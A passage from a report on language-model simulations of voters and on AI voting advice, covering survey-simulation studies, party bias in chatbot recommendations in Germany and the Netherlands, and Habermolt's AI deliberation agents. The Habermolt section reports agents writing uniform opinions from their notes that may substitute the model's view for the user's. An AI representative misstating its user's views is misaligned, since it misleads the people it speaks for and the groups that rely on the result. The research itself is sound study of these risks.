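Here *V* is the variance of the voters' positions and *P* is the variance of the proposals' positions, on the simulated map (*s*) and the human map (*h*). The fit between the two sets of proposals, *ρ*, runs from 0 to 1. If simulated voters were as spread out relative to their proposals as people are, the fraction would be 1 and the measured share would be *ρ*². For two unrelated maps of 90 proposals, *ρ*² averages between 0.01 and 0.02, so simulated voters with a human spread could score less than 2%.

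The simulated and human maps matched poorly. The distances between proposals on the two maps had a correlation of only 0.02 to 0.14 in Chile. The correlation was highest in France, at 0.24 to 0.31, as was the measured variance. The study is good evidence that the simulated publics were organised differently from the real ones, but the 0.4 to 10.5% range is not the share of human diversity that the models preserved.

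### Two surveys with opposite results

Surveys allow a more direct comparison because everyone answers the same questions. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, had GPT-5.4 answer 27 questions on immigration and ethics as each of 2,012 Singaporeans. For each person, the model received 14 background facts and answered 30 times.

GPT-5.4's average answers were moderately accurate, but the standard deviation of its answers was only about 24% of the human figure, which makes the variance about 6% of the human variance. Giving the model all the questions at once made almost no difference, with a standard deviation 23% of the human figure.

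The simulated answers to eight questions had no spread. Seven of these asked whether an offence such as theft or terrorism can be justified, and GPT-5.4 always answered "never". It came much closer to the human spread on homosexuality, with 66 to 70% of the human standard deviation. Lam and colleagues describe homosexuality as the one moral issue that currently divides Singapore.

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, found far more variety. Three open models predicted how about 600 Taiwanese respondents had answered 14 political questions. For comparison, the researchers trained a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, on about 960 people at a time from the same survey.

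| Method | Standard deviation kept | Variance kept | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 85% | 72% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 84% | 71% | 52.1% |
| Gemma3 27B | 67% | 45% | 47.6% |
| Random forest | 72% | 52% | 58.3% |

Both studies compare standard deviations question by question, so the measure can't explain why the Taiwanese and Singaporean results disagree. Averaging the questions does make the Taiwanese result look somewhat better than it is, because too much spread on one question offsets too little on another. The language models' answers had only 32 to 46% of the human spread on whether a strong leader would be good for the country, but on independence or unification with China, gpt-oss reached 124% and Qwen 112%.

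The random forest is also an easy baseline to beat on diversity. It predicts each person's most likely answer, and these predictions vary less than real answers because they leave out the minority answers in each group. Drawing answers at random from the population's totals would keep about 100% of the spread without using any information about the individual.

Some of the variety in the language models' answers did not match the variety in people's. On the independence question, the models were right 23% of the time on average, compared with 56% for the random forest. Overall, Qwen was 5.5 points more accurate than a rule that gives everyone the most common answer.

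Differences in the prompts most likely explain the disagreement. Lam and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only background facts. Ku and colleagues included each person's real answers to 28 related questions, along with the share of the population that chose each answer to the questions being predicted.

A comparison within the Taiwanese study supports this explanation. A statistical model given only background facts kept 38% of the standard deviation, while a random forest given the 28 answers as well kept 72%. The methods differ, so the extra information may not explain the whole gap. The population totals may have helped the language models too, by showing how divided the public was. Running the language models without the totals, and then without the 28 answers, would separate the two effects.

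The choice of questions explains a smaller part of the difference. Without the eight questions on which GPT-5.4 was unanimous, its average in Singapore would rise from 24% to about 34%, still far below the Taiwanese figures. The choice of model also matters, since Gemma3, given the same prompts as Qwen and gpt-oss, kept less variety than the random forest.

### Realistic answers from unrealistic people

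A realistic spread of answers on every question does not show that any simulated voter resembles a real one. Kumagae and Kaneko tested this with 100 questions from each of two American surveys. They compared 100 people with 100 simulated respondents of the same background, and measured how much each person's answers differed from those of the most similar simulated respondent.

The score is the distance within which 95% of the people had a match among the simulated respondents, divided by the equivalent distance among the people themselves. A score of 1 means that the simulated respondents cover the population as well as another human sample would, and higher scores mean worse coverage.

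| Source of the respondents | Values survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

The independent draws sample each answer from the human totals for that question, regardless of the person's other answers. A copula is a statistical model that also reproduces how pairs of answers correlate. Both methods used the real answers of the people they were compared with, so the language models were at a disadvantage.

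To reduce that disadvantage, Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to match the human totals on every question. The scores improved to 1.13–1.15 on the values survey and 1.18–1.23 on the election survey, slightly better than independent draws but still worse than the copula. Because the totals now matched, the remaining gap must come from how answers to different questions combine.

Llama-3.3-70B's simulated respondents stayed close to typical people, so people with unusual views had no good match. On the election survey, GPT-5.4-nano often produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent.

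Adding simulated respondents improved scores only slowly. With 10,000 of them for every 100 people, three open models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the values survey, while independent draws reached 1.00. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly did better than smaller models from the same companies, but neither matched the copula.

### Voters who follow the party line

Stereotyping is clearest in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026). Bang, Kim and Min gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American respondents and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. In this table, 1 is the human level. The figures for GPT-6.1 Sol come from one survey, and those for the other models come from three.

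| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.6–2.4 | 2.0–3.2 | 4.7 |
| Share of variance explained by party | 2.5–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 7.6 |
| Standard deviation within a party | 0.8–0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Real Democrats and Republicans often depart from their party on particular issues, but the simulated ones rarely did. GPT-6.1 Sol, which Bang and colleagues tested in October 2026, was the most extreme on every measure. It answered all 14 questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent, so the gap between it and the other two models is hard to interpret. There is no sign that newer commercial models have stopped exaggerating party loyalty.

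Models don't always exaggerate the links between opinions. In Singapore, GPT-5.4 made the links between opinions on immigration too weak and those between ethical views slightly too strong. The American surveys cover political issues on which the parties have well-known positions, and a model that relies on party will exaggerate the links most on such issues.

### What training does to variety

Gaps in the training data are one possible cause of uniform answers. Lam and colleagues suggest that models have seen too little text about Singapore to represent its people well. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, and it can't explain why a model's answers become more uniform during later training.

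Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a helpful assistant through further training, called post-training. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three models before and after post-training, using 59 questions on economic issues from an American survey. The researchers had each model answer as individual members of the public and compared the totals with people's. They also asked each model to estimate the percentage of people who would give each answer.

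The table shows the share of answers that would have to change to match the human totals, so lower is better. An even split across the four options scores 0.271.

| Model | Individual answers, before | Individual answers, after | Estimated percentages, before | Estimated percentages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
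| Olmo-3-32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made the individual answers much less realistic, even at a temperature of 1.5. It also increased the simulated differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, from about 70% of their real size in the base models to about twice their real size.

The base models did not do especially well by this measure either. Their individual answers were about as accurate as assigning each option a 25% probability. They did clearly better on a second measure that gives credit for choosing a neighbouring answer on the scale.

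In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss of diversity through each stage of training. They had versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model answer each prompt 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The figures are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Stage | Reasoning version | Standard version |
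|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left | 38 | 34 |

The reasoning version lost most of its variety while imitating examples written by only two other models. The standard version learned from a wider range of sources and lost less at this stage. Versions that skipped the first two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning, where a model earns rewards for good answers, kept 93% of their variety on average. Switching off the written reasoning did not restore the variety, so the loss is in the model itself rather than in how it answers.

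Preference training, which teaches a model to give the answers that raters like, is the most commonly suggested cause. If raters tend to like familiar answers, the model will learn to give typical ones. In a common form of this training, the ideal result is

$$p(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where *p*₀ is an answer's original probability, *r* is its score from the raters, and *β* sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose a model gives two opposing opinions with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and raters score the first slightly higher, by 0.2. With *β* at 0.1, its probability rises to 92%. A slight preference among raters can therefore almost eliminate a minority view.

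The 23-point loss in the standard version fits this explanation. The reasoning version lost only 4 points, perhaps because it had little variety left to lose. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on diversity in models' output, also cites a 2025 study of simulated people by Murthy and colleagues. They found that models with preference training expressed less varied associations and perspectives across personas than models trained only to follow instructions.

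Neither comparison shows that a taste for typical answers is responsible, because preference training changes many things at once. Karouzos and colleagues also measured differences between texts, not votes, and some of the lost variety was wrong answers. Researchers could test the explanation by training two copies of a model on the same answers, adjusting the ratings for familiarity for only one copy, and comparing how the two vote.

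Training models to refuse harmful requests does not make answers more uniform in every model. When Ku and colleagues removed the tendency to refuse from their three models, the share of the standard deviation that the models kept rose from 85 to 90% for gpt-oss, but fell from 84 to 76% for Qwen and from 67 to 45% for Gemma.

### Asking for percentages instead of votes

When a model's answers to one question vary too little, the quickest remedy is to ask it for the whole distribution of answers. When Grief-Albert and colleagues did this, the error of the post-trained Olmo-3-32B fell from 0.427 to 0.185. Claude Opus 4.6, the only commercial model they tested, had the lowest error, 0.142. The smallest model was still slightly worse than assigning 25% to every option.

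Estimated percentages are suitable for forecasting vote totals, but they don't show who votes for what. A researcher who turned them into ballots by drawing each answer separately would get the same kind of independent draws as in Kumagae and Kaneko's test, plus any errors in the percentages. Those ballots would lack the links between one person's choices that a rule such as equal shares depends on.

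### Telling the model more about each voter

The Taiwanese results suggest that real answers to other questions add useful variety, but invented details are less reliable. Bang and colleagues tried higher temperatures, made-up life stories and an instruction saying that people often hold mixed views. These changes weakened the exaggerated links between issues, mainly by making each simulated person less consistent.

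With Qwen, the simulated people produced by the selected versions of these methods changed sides on an issue in 15 to 18% of cases when asked twice, compared with 8% for real respondents asked again after ten days. When the researchers forced the simulated people to answer more consistently, the exaggerated links returned.

Bang and colleagues' method randomly assigns each simulated voter fixed traits, including a level of interest in politics, a set of values and, for many voters, views on particular issues that differ from their party's. It also adjusts the answers to match real totals within each party.

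On one survey, with Qwen at 90% of human consistency, the new method had an error of 1.65 in the links between issues, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative. Two samples of real people differed by 1.10, so the new method removed almost half of the alternative's error above that level. The results for GPT-6.1 Sol were mixed. After the adjustment to party totals, the simple instruction about mixed views had an error of 1.91, compared with 2.22 for the new method.

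Because the peculiarities are random, they can make a simulated electorate more realistic but can't help predict what an absent voter wants. The voter's own answers to related questions could help with both tasks, though in Taiwan the language models were wrong about half the time even when given 28 such answers.

Another way to connect a simulated voter's answers is to show the model the answers it has already given for that voter. In Kumagae and Kaneko's test, showing the full list instead of up to three earlier answers improved coverage for all six models on both surveys. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia tried something similar with Qwen3-8B, variance on the map rose from 1.6% to 6.6% of the human figure, but agreement with individual Chileans fell from 52.9% to 49.0%.

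### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning (further training on a particular kind of data) can make individual predictions more accurate while making the overall spread of answers match people's less well. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary persona prompts with two kinds of fine-tuning. The table gives the results on an international values survey. The distance is how far answers would have to move along the scale to match people's, so lower is better.

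| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, answers right | Llama-3.1-8B, distance | Qwen3.5-9B, answers right | Qwen3.5-9B, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 37.4% | 0.266 | 40.3% | 0.272 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 48.1% | 0.288 | 46.8% | 0.318 |
| Separate modules | 48.4% | 0.172 | 48.9% | 0.176 |

Standard fine-tuning may have taught the models to give the most likely answer, much as the random forest in Taiwan does. Choosing the most likely answer makes more answers correct but removes minority views.

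Cao and colleagues instead train a small module of extra parameters for each characteristic, such as a country or an age group. To simulate a voter, they add together the modules that match the voter's description, which also works for combinations of characteristics that were not in the training data. The method improved both accuracy and spread.

Two people with the same description still get the same modules, so the method can't represent lasting differences between them. It also needs survey answers from people with each characteristic, so a city that wanted to use it for a budget vote would first have to ask many residents about similar projects.

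## Voting advice and AI representatives in use

Several of the problems found in experiments also appear in systems that people can already use. These systems differ in how directly a model's choice affects the outcome. A chatbot that recommends a party affects an election only if voters follow its advice. On the deliberation platform Habermolt, AI agents rank proposals for their users, and the rankings decide which proposal wins. A campaign that tests its messages on simulated voters may change what real voters hear, but the real voters still choose for themselves. No public body counts a ballot cast by a language model in any of these cases, though a vote elsewhere might accept one.

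### Asking Gemini how 6,022 Germans should vote

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash as a voting adviser, using survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. Gemini received each person's positions on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy (on a scale from 1 to 11) and how important each issue was to that person (from 1 to 5). It received no information about age, education or past votes. It then named the party that the person should vote for.

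The researchers compared its advice with a simple rule that picks the party closest to the voter:

$$\text{distance} = \sum_i w_i\,|x_i - z_i|$$

Here *x* is the voter's position on an issue, *z* is the party's position according to a survey of experts, and *w* is how important the issue is to the voter. An invented example shows how the formula works.

| Issue | Importance | Voter | Party A | Party B |
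|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 5 | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| Taxes | 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Climate | 3 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Weighted distance | | | 10 | 23 |

The rule recommends party A. An adviser that wrongly placed A at 5 on immigration would calculate a distance of 25 and recommend B, the more extreme party.

Gemini chose the same party as the rule for 68% of voters, but its errors favoured the far-right AfD, which it recommended to 29% of voters, compared with 19% under the rule. Just under 15% of respondents said they had voted for the AfD, but this is probably too low, since the party won 20.8% in the election. The rule's 19% is therefore the better comparison. Gemini recommended the far-left party Die Linke to under 2% of voters, compared with 5% under the rule, and hardly ever recommended the BSW, which had split from Die Linke.

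Most of the errors were between parties on the same side of politics. The extra AfD recommendations went mainly to voters whom the rule matched with the conservative CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, and voters who missed out on a Die Linke recommendation mostly got the centre-left SPD instead.

Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training data, or that Gemini may place the CDU/CSU at a more moderate position on immigration than the experts do. The second explanation would have the same effect as the misplaced party in the example. To test it, researchers could prompt Gemini to place every party on the three scales, then apply the rule to those positions. If the AfD's share rose to 29%, Gemini's placement of the parties would explain the bias.

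A possible mix-up in the tax scale could also help explain why Gemini so rarely recommended Die Linke. In the paper's description of the survey, 1 means lower taxes, but in the prompt, 1 means more services and higher taxes. According to a footnote, the researchers reversed the scale, which would resolve the conflict if they did so before giving Gemini the data. Otherwise, Gemini would have treated supporters of more public spending as supporters of tax cuts. The files the researchers uploaded would show which scale Gemini received.

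In a repeat of the whole test, 85% of voters got the same recommendation as before. Each party's total was almost identical, so the lean towards the AfD remained.

### Whether the advice was better than the voters' own choices

For just over half of the voters, Gemini recommended a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for. It recommended the party they had voted for to just over a third, and one further from their views to about 12%. The average gain was equivalent to moving about 1.5 points closer to the party on an issue of the highest importance. Gains were 43% larger for the people least interested in politics than for the most interested, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated.

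These results show that Gemini can use a voter's stated views, but they are weak evidence that its advice would have served people better. The measure covers only the three issues Gemini was given. Voters may also have considered pensions, the war in Ukraine, a party's leader or its chance of joining a government. The simple rule can never do worse than the voter's own choice by this measure, so almost any adviser that uses the three answers sensibly should produce gains.

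Gemini's task was also easier than it would be in an ordinary conversation. It received clear numerical answers, in tables of 20 voters at a time, whereas a real user might mention only one issue. Atkinson and Saproza point out that a user's earlier conversations could also influence the advice.

### The Dutch regulator's test

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested four chatbots before the parliamentary election of October 2025. It used statements from two established voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, to build voter profiles matching each party's positions. It then asked the chatbots for the three most suitable parties and checked whether they fitted the profile (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, 2026). The chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, and each party in parliament had 200 profiles (Paternoster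 and Nilsson-Julien, *Fact check*, 2025).

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reported in *AP warns* (2025) that over 56% of the chatbots' first choices went to two parties, the far-right PVV and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA.

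Fifteen parties had won seats at the previous election. If the profiles were split equally among them, an accurate adviser would have put these two first only about 13% of the time. The chatbots almost never recommended some of the others, including the Christian Democratic CDA and the farmers' party BBB, even to profiles that matched those parties' positions exactly.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this a vacuum-cleaner effect, because one party on each side draws in the voters around it. The German result was similar, but the Dutch centre fared much worse. In Germany, Gemini's totals for the CDU/CSU, SPD and Greens were close to the respondents' actual votes. More parties hold seats in the Netherlands, and many have similar positions, which may make them harder to tell apart. The two tests also used different models and kinds of profile, so they can't show which difference mattered.

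The Dutch test has a clearer right answer than the German one because each profile comes from a known party's positions. But its profiles don't represent the Dutch electorate, in which some parties have many more supporters than others. The 56% therefore measures how badly the chatbots distinguished between parties, not the share of real users they would have directed to those two parties.

### How the question changes the favourite

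Chatbots can recommend different parties even when users say nothing about their views. IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for* describes a test in which 47 employees of the Dutch broadcaster BNR asked four chatbots which single party to choose if they wanted the country to do well. ChatGPT named the centrist party D66 about three quarters of the time, and Grok usually named the conservative-liberal VVD. Gemini's answer varied, partly with the user's chat history, and Microsoft's Copilot declined to name a party.

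This question measures a chatbot's default preference, while the regulator's test measures which party it recommends given a voter's views. A chatbot with only a mild default preference could still recommend the PVV to almost every right-wing voter, and a company that tested only the default would miss this.

OpenAI said before the 2024 American election that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, but Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried would usually name a party when pressed. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini also tend to favour certain Danish parties.

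Some people have built voting aids on these models. In *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, a written exchange between a Dutch MP and the interior minister, Bikker and Heerma (2026) discuss several that appeared before the municipal elections of March 2026. One, keus.nl, ran on Anthropic's Claude, and its maker took it offline. According to press reports cited in the exchange, some aids recommended parties that weren't standing. The minister had no figures on how many people had used the aids, and said no Dutch authority had the power to act against an unreliable AI voting aid.

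Chatbots with a narrower task may avoid some of these errors. Wahl.Chat, launched before the 2025 German election, answers questions about what parties propose. Its co-creator Michel Schimpf told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that it relies on party manifestos and tells users when a party hasn't addressed a point. It can still misread a manifesto, but users can check its answers against the text, whereas no comparable document explains why ChatGPT favors D66.

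### From biased advice to votes

These tests show what real products recommend, but they can't show whether chatbots changed anyone's vote. The German respondents had voted before Gemini received their answers, and the Dutch profiles didn't belong to real people.

The effect of AI voting advice depends on how many people ask for it and how many follow it. In a Dutch survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 8.4% of those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% of those 55 and over.

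Suppose 10% of voters ask a chatbot for advice and a quarter of them follow it. If the chatbot recommends a party to 29% of these users when it is the best match for only 19%, the party's national share will be 0.25 percentage points higher than with accurate advice. Such a gain would rarely decide which party comes first, but it could matter to a small party such as the BSW, which finished just short of the 5% it needed to enter parliament in 2025. As with the errors in replayed elections, a bias common to all users' advice doesn't cancel out when more people ask.

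Measuring a chatbot's effect on votes would take an experiment with people who haven't yet voted. Researchers could randomly assign some of them to consult the chatbot and compare their votes with those of the rest. Without this comparison, researchers couldn't know how the chatbot's users would have voted unaided.

### How Habermolt's agents speak for people

An AI representative can affect a result without its user making a further decision. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. It works in several steps:

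1. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the person's views.
2. At intervals that the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those on which it judges that it knows enough.
3. It writes a short opinion in the user's name. It can also propose a statement for the whole group to adopt.
4. It ranks all the proposed statements, and the Schulze method selects a winner.

The Schulze method compares the statements in pairs. A statement wins if more agents prefer it than prefer the other statement in every pairing. If the pairings form a loop, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares the strengths of the chains of victories that connect the statements.

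Agents can join at any time, so new statements often arrive after other agents have ranked the list. The platform places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider it. Users can correct an opinion, a ranking or the notes at any time, and the platform recalculates the result. A weekly email shows each user one recent action that another language model flags as likely to misrepresent them.

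When Low and colleagues wrote their paper, Habermolt had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. They give little information about its users. People who sign up for an experimental AI platform are unlikely to be typical of the public, so the site is better evidence of how such agents behave than of what a population wants.

### Whether the agents represent their users

Low and colleagues tested the agents' faithfulness indirectly, by measuring how similar the opinions in each deliberation were. They converted each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between pairs, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

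| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From its notes, without asking the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| Through an agent that the user ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

Agents that worked from their notes wrote more uniform opinions than those that had just interviewed their users. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions based on longer notes were slightly more alike. Like the narrow spread of opinion in simulated surveys, this suggests that the model's own view of a topic can replace the user's.

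The evidence is inconclusive because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and those users may have held more varied views. Similarity also doesn't measure accuracy, since users who agree should have similar opinions. For a direct test, users could write their own opinions and rank the statements before seeing their agents' versions.

Users' corrections provide a little direct evidence. Some softened claims that were too strong, for example by changing "essential" to "supporting" or "always" to "generally". Others added a consideration the agent had left out, or asked for simpler language. The agents' instructions may have caused some of these errors, because they require a clear opening claim and forbid words such as "however" and any attempt to present both sides. An agent following them would have trouble accurately representing a user with mixed feelings.

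Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the platform, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may not have read what their agents wrote. Correcting the notes also affects only future opinions, so a user whose agent has repeated an error in 20 deliberations has to find and fix it in each one.

Low and colleagues also compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods, using the opinions from ten deliberations. Two language models judged which statements represented the agents best, and Habermolt's method scored highest with both. But these judgments were based on the agents' notes and opinions, and the users were not consulted. If an agent had misunderstood its user, a statement that repeated the mistake could still score well.

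The judges also disagreed widely about some methods. When a single model was instructed to be specific when writing a statement, one judge preferred the result to the standard version in 26% of clear-cut comparisons, and the other in 87%. The ranking of methods may therefore depend partly on the choice of judge.

### Synthetic voters in campaign research

Campaigns could use simulated voters in place of a focus group, a small group of people who discuss a candidate or message while researchers listen. There is less public evidence of this use than of language models being used for voting advice. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed two researchers ahead of the American midterm elections. The introduction includes the prediction that the technique is "coming soon to a campaign near you".

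One of them, Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, co-wrote *Fake Plastic Voters*, a paper on when political parties can use simulated focus groups. Novelli and colleagues advise against using the simulations to learn how people feel about an issue or how they make sense of politics, because a simulation leaves out the silences, embarrassment and body language that make a real discussion informative.

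They are more open to simulations that help a party decide what to do, such as which message to test. Whether they accept a simulation depends on the risk of the decision and on how closely the simulated voters resemble real ones. Internal brainstorming carries little risk, because the party can drop a bad idea. Novelli says a party should not rely on a simulation to decide whether to enter an alliance.

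Novelli considers a chatbot with an invented persona the least realistic option and a digital twin of a real person the most realistic, but twins raise legal problems and need more computing power. Novelli prefers a synthetic population that matches the public's overall characteristics without copying individuals.

These rules are a sensible guide to risk, but a campaign would still need to measure how realistic its simulation is. More personal data doesn't guarantee a closer match, as with Habermolt's longer notes. Novelli also warns that language models reproduce unusual people badly, as in the simulated surveys. This matters because the voters a campaign most wants to understand may be those who don't fit their party's usual profile.

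A campaign could check its simulation by showing the same messages to real voters and seeing whether they prefer the same one as the simulated voters. As with elections, correctly predicting the response to one message wouldn't guarantee a correct prediction for the next.

Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a researcher at Syracuse University, told Karpas that she worries about politicians using AI to gauge public opinion and then repeating the result to the public. If people adjust their views to what politicians say, later polls could appear to confirm a simulation that was wrong at first. A campaign can guard against this in its own tests by recording real voters' opinions before it uses the simulated results in public.
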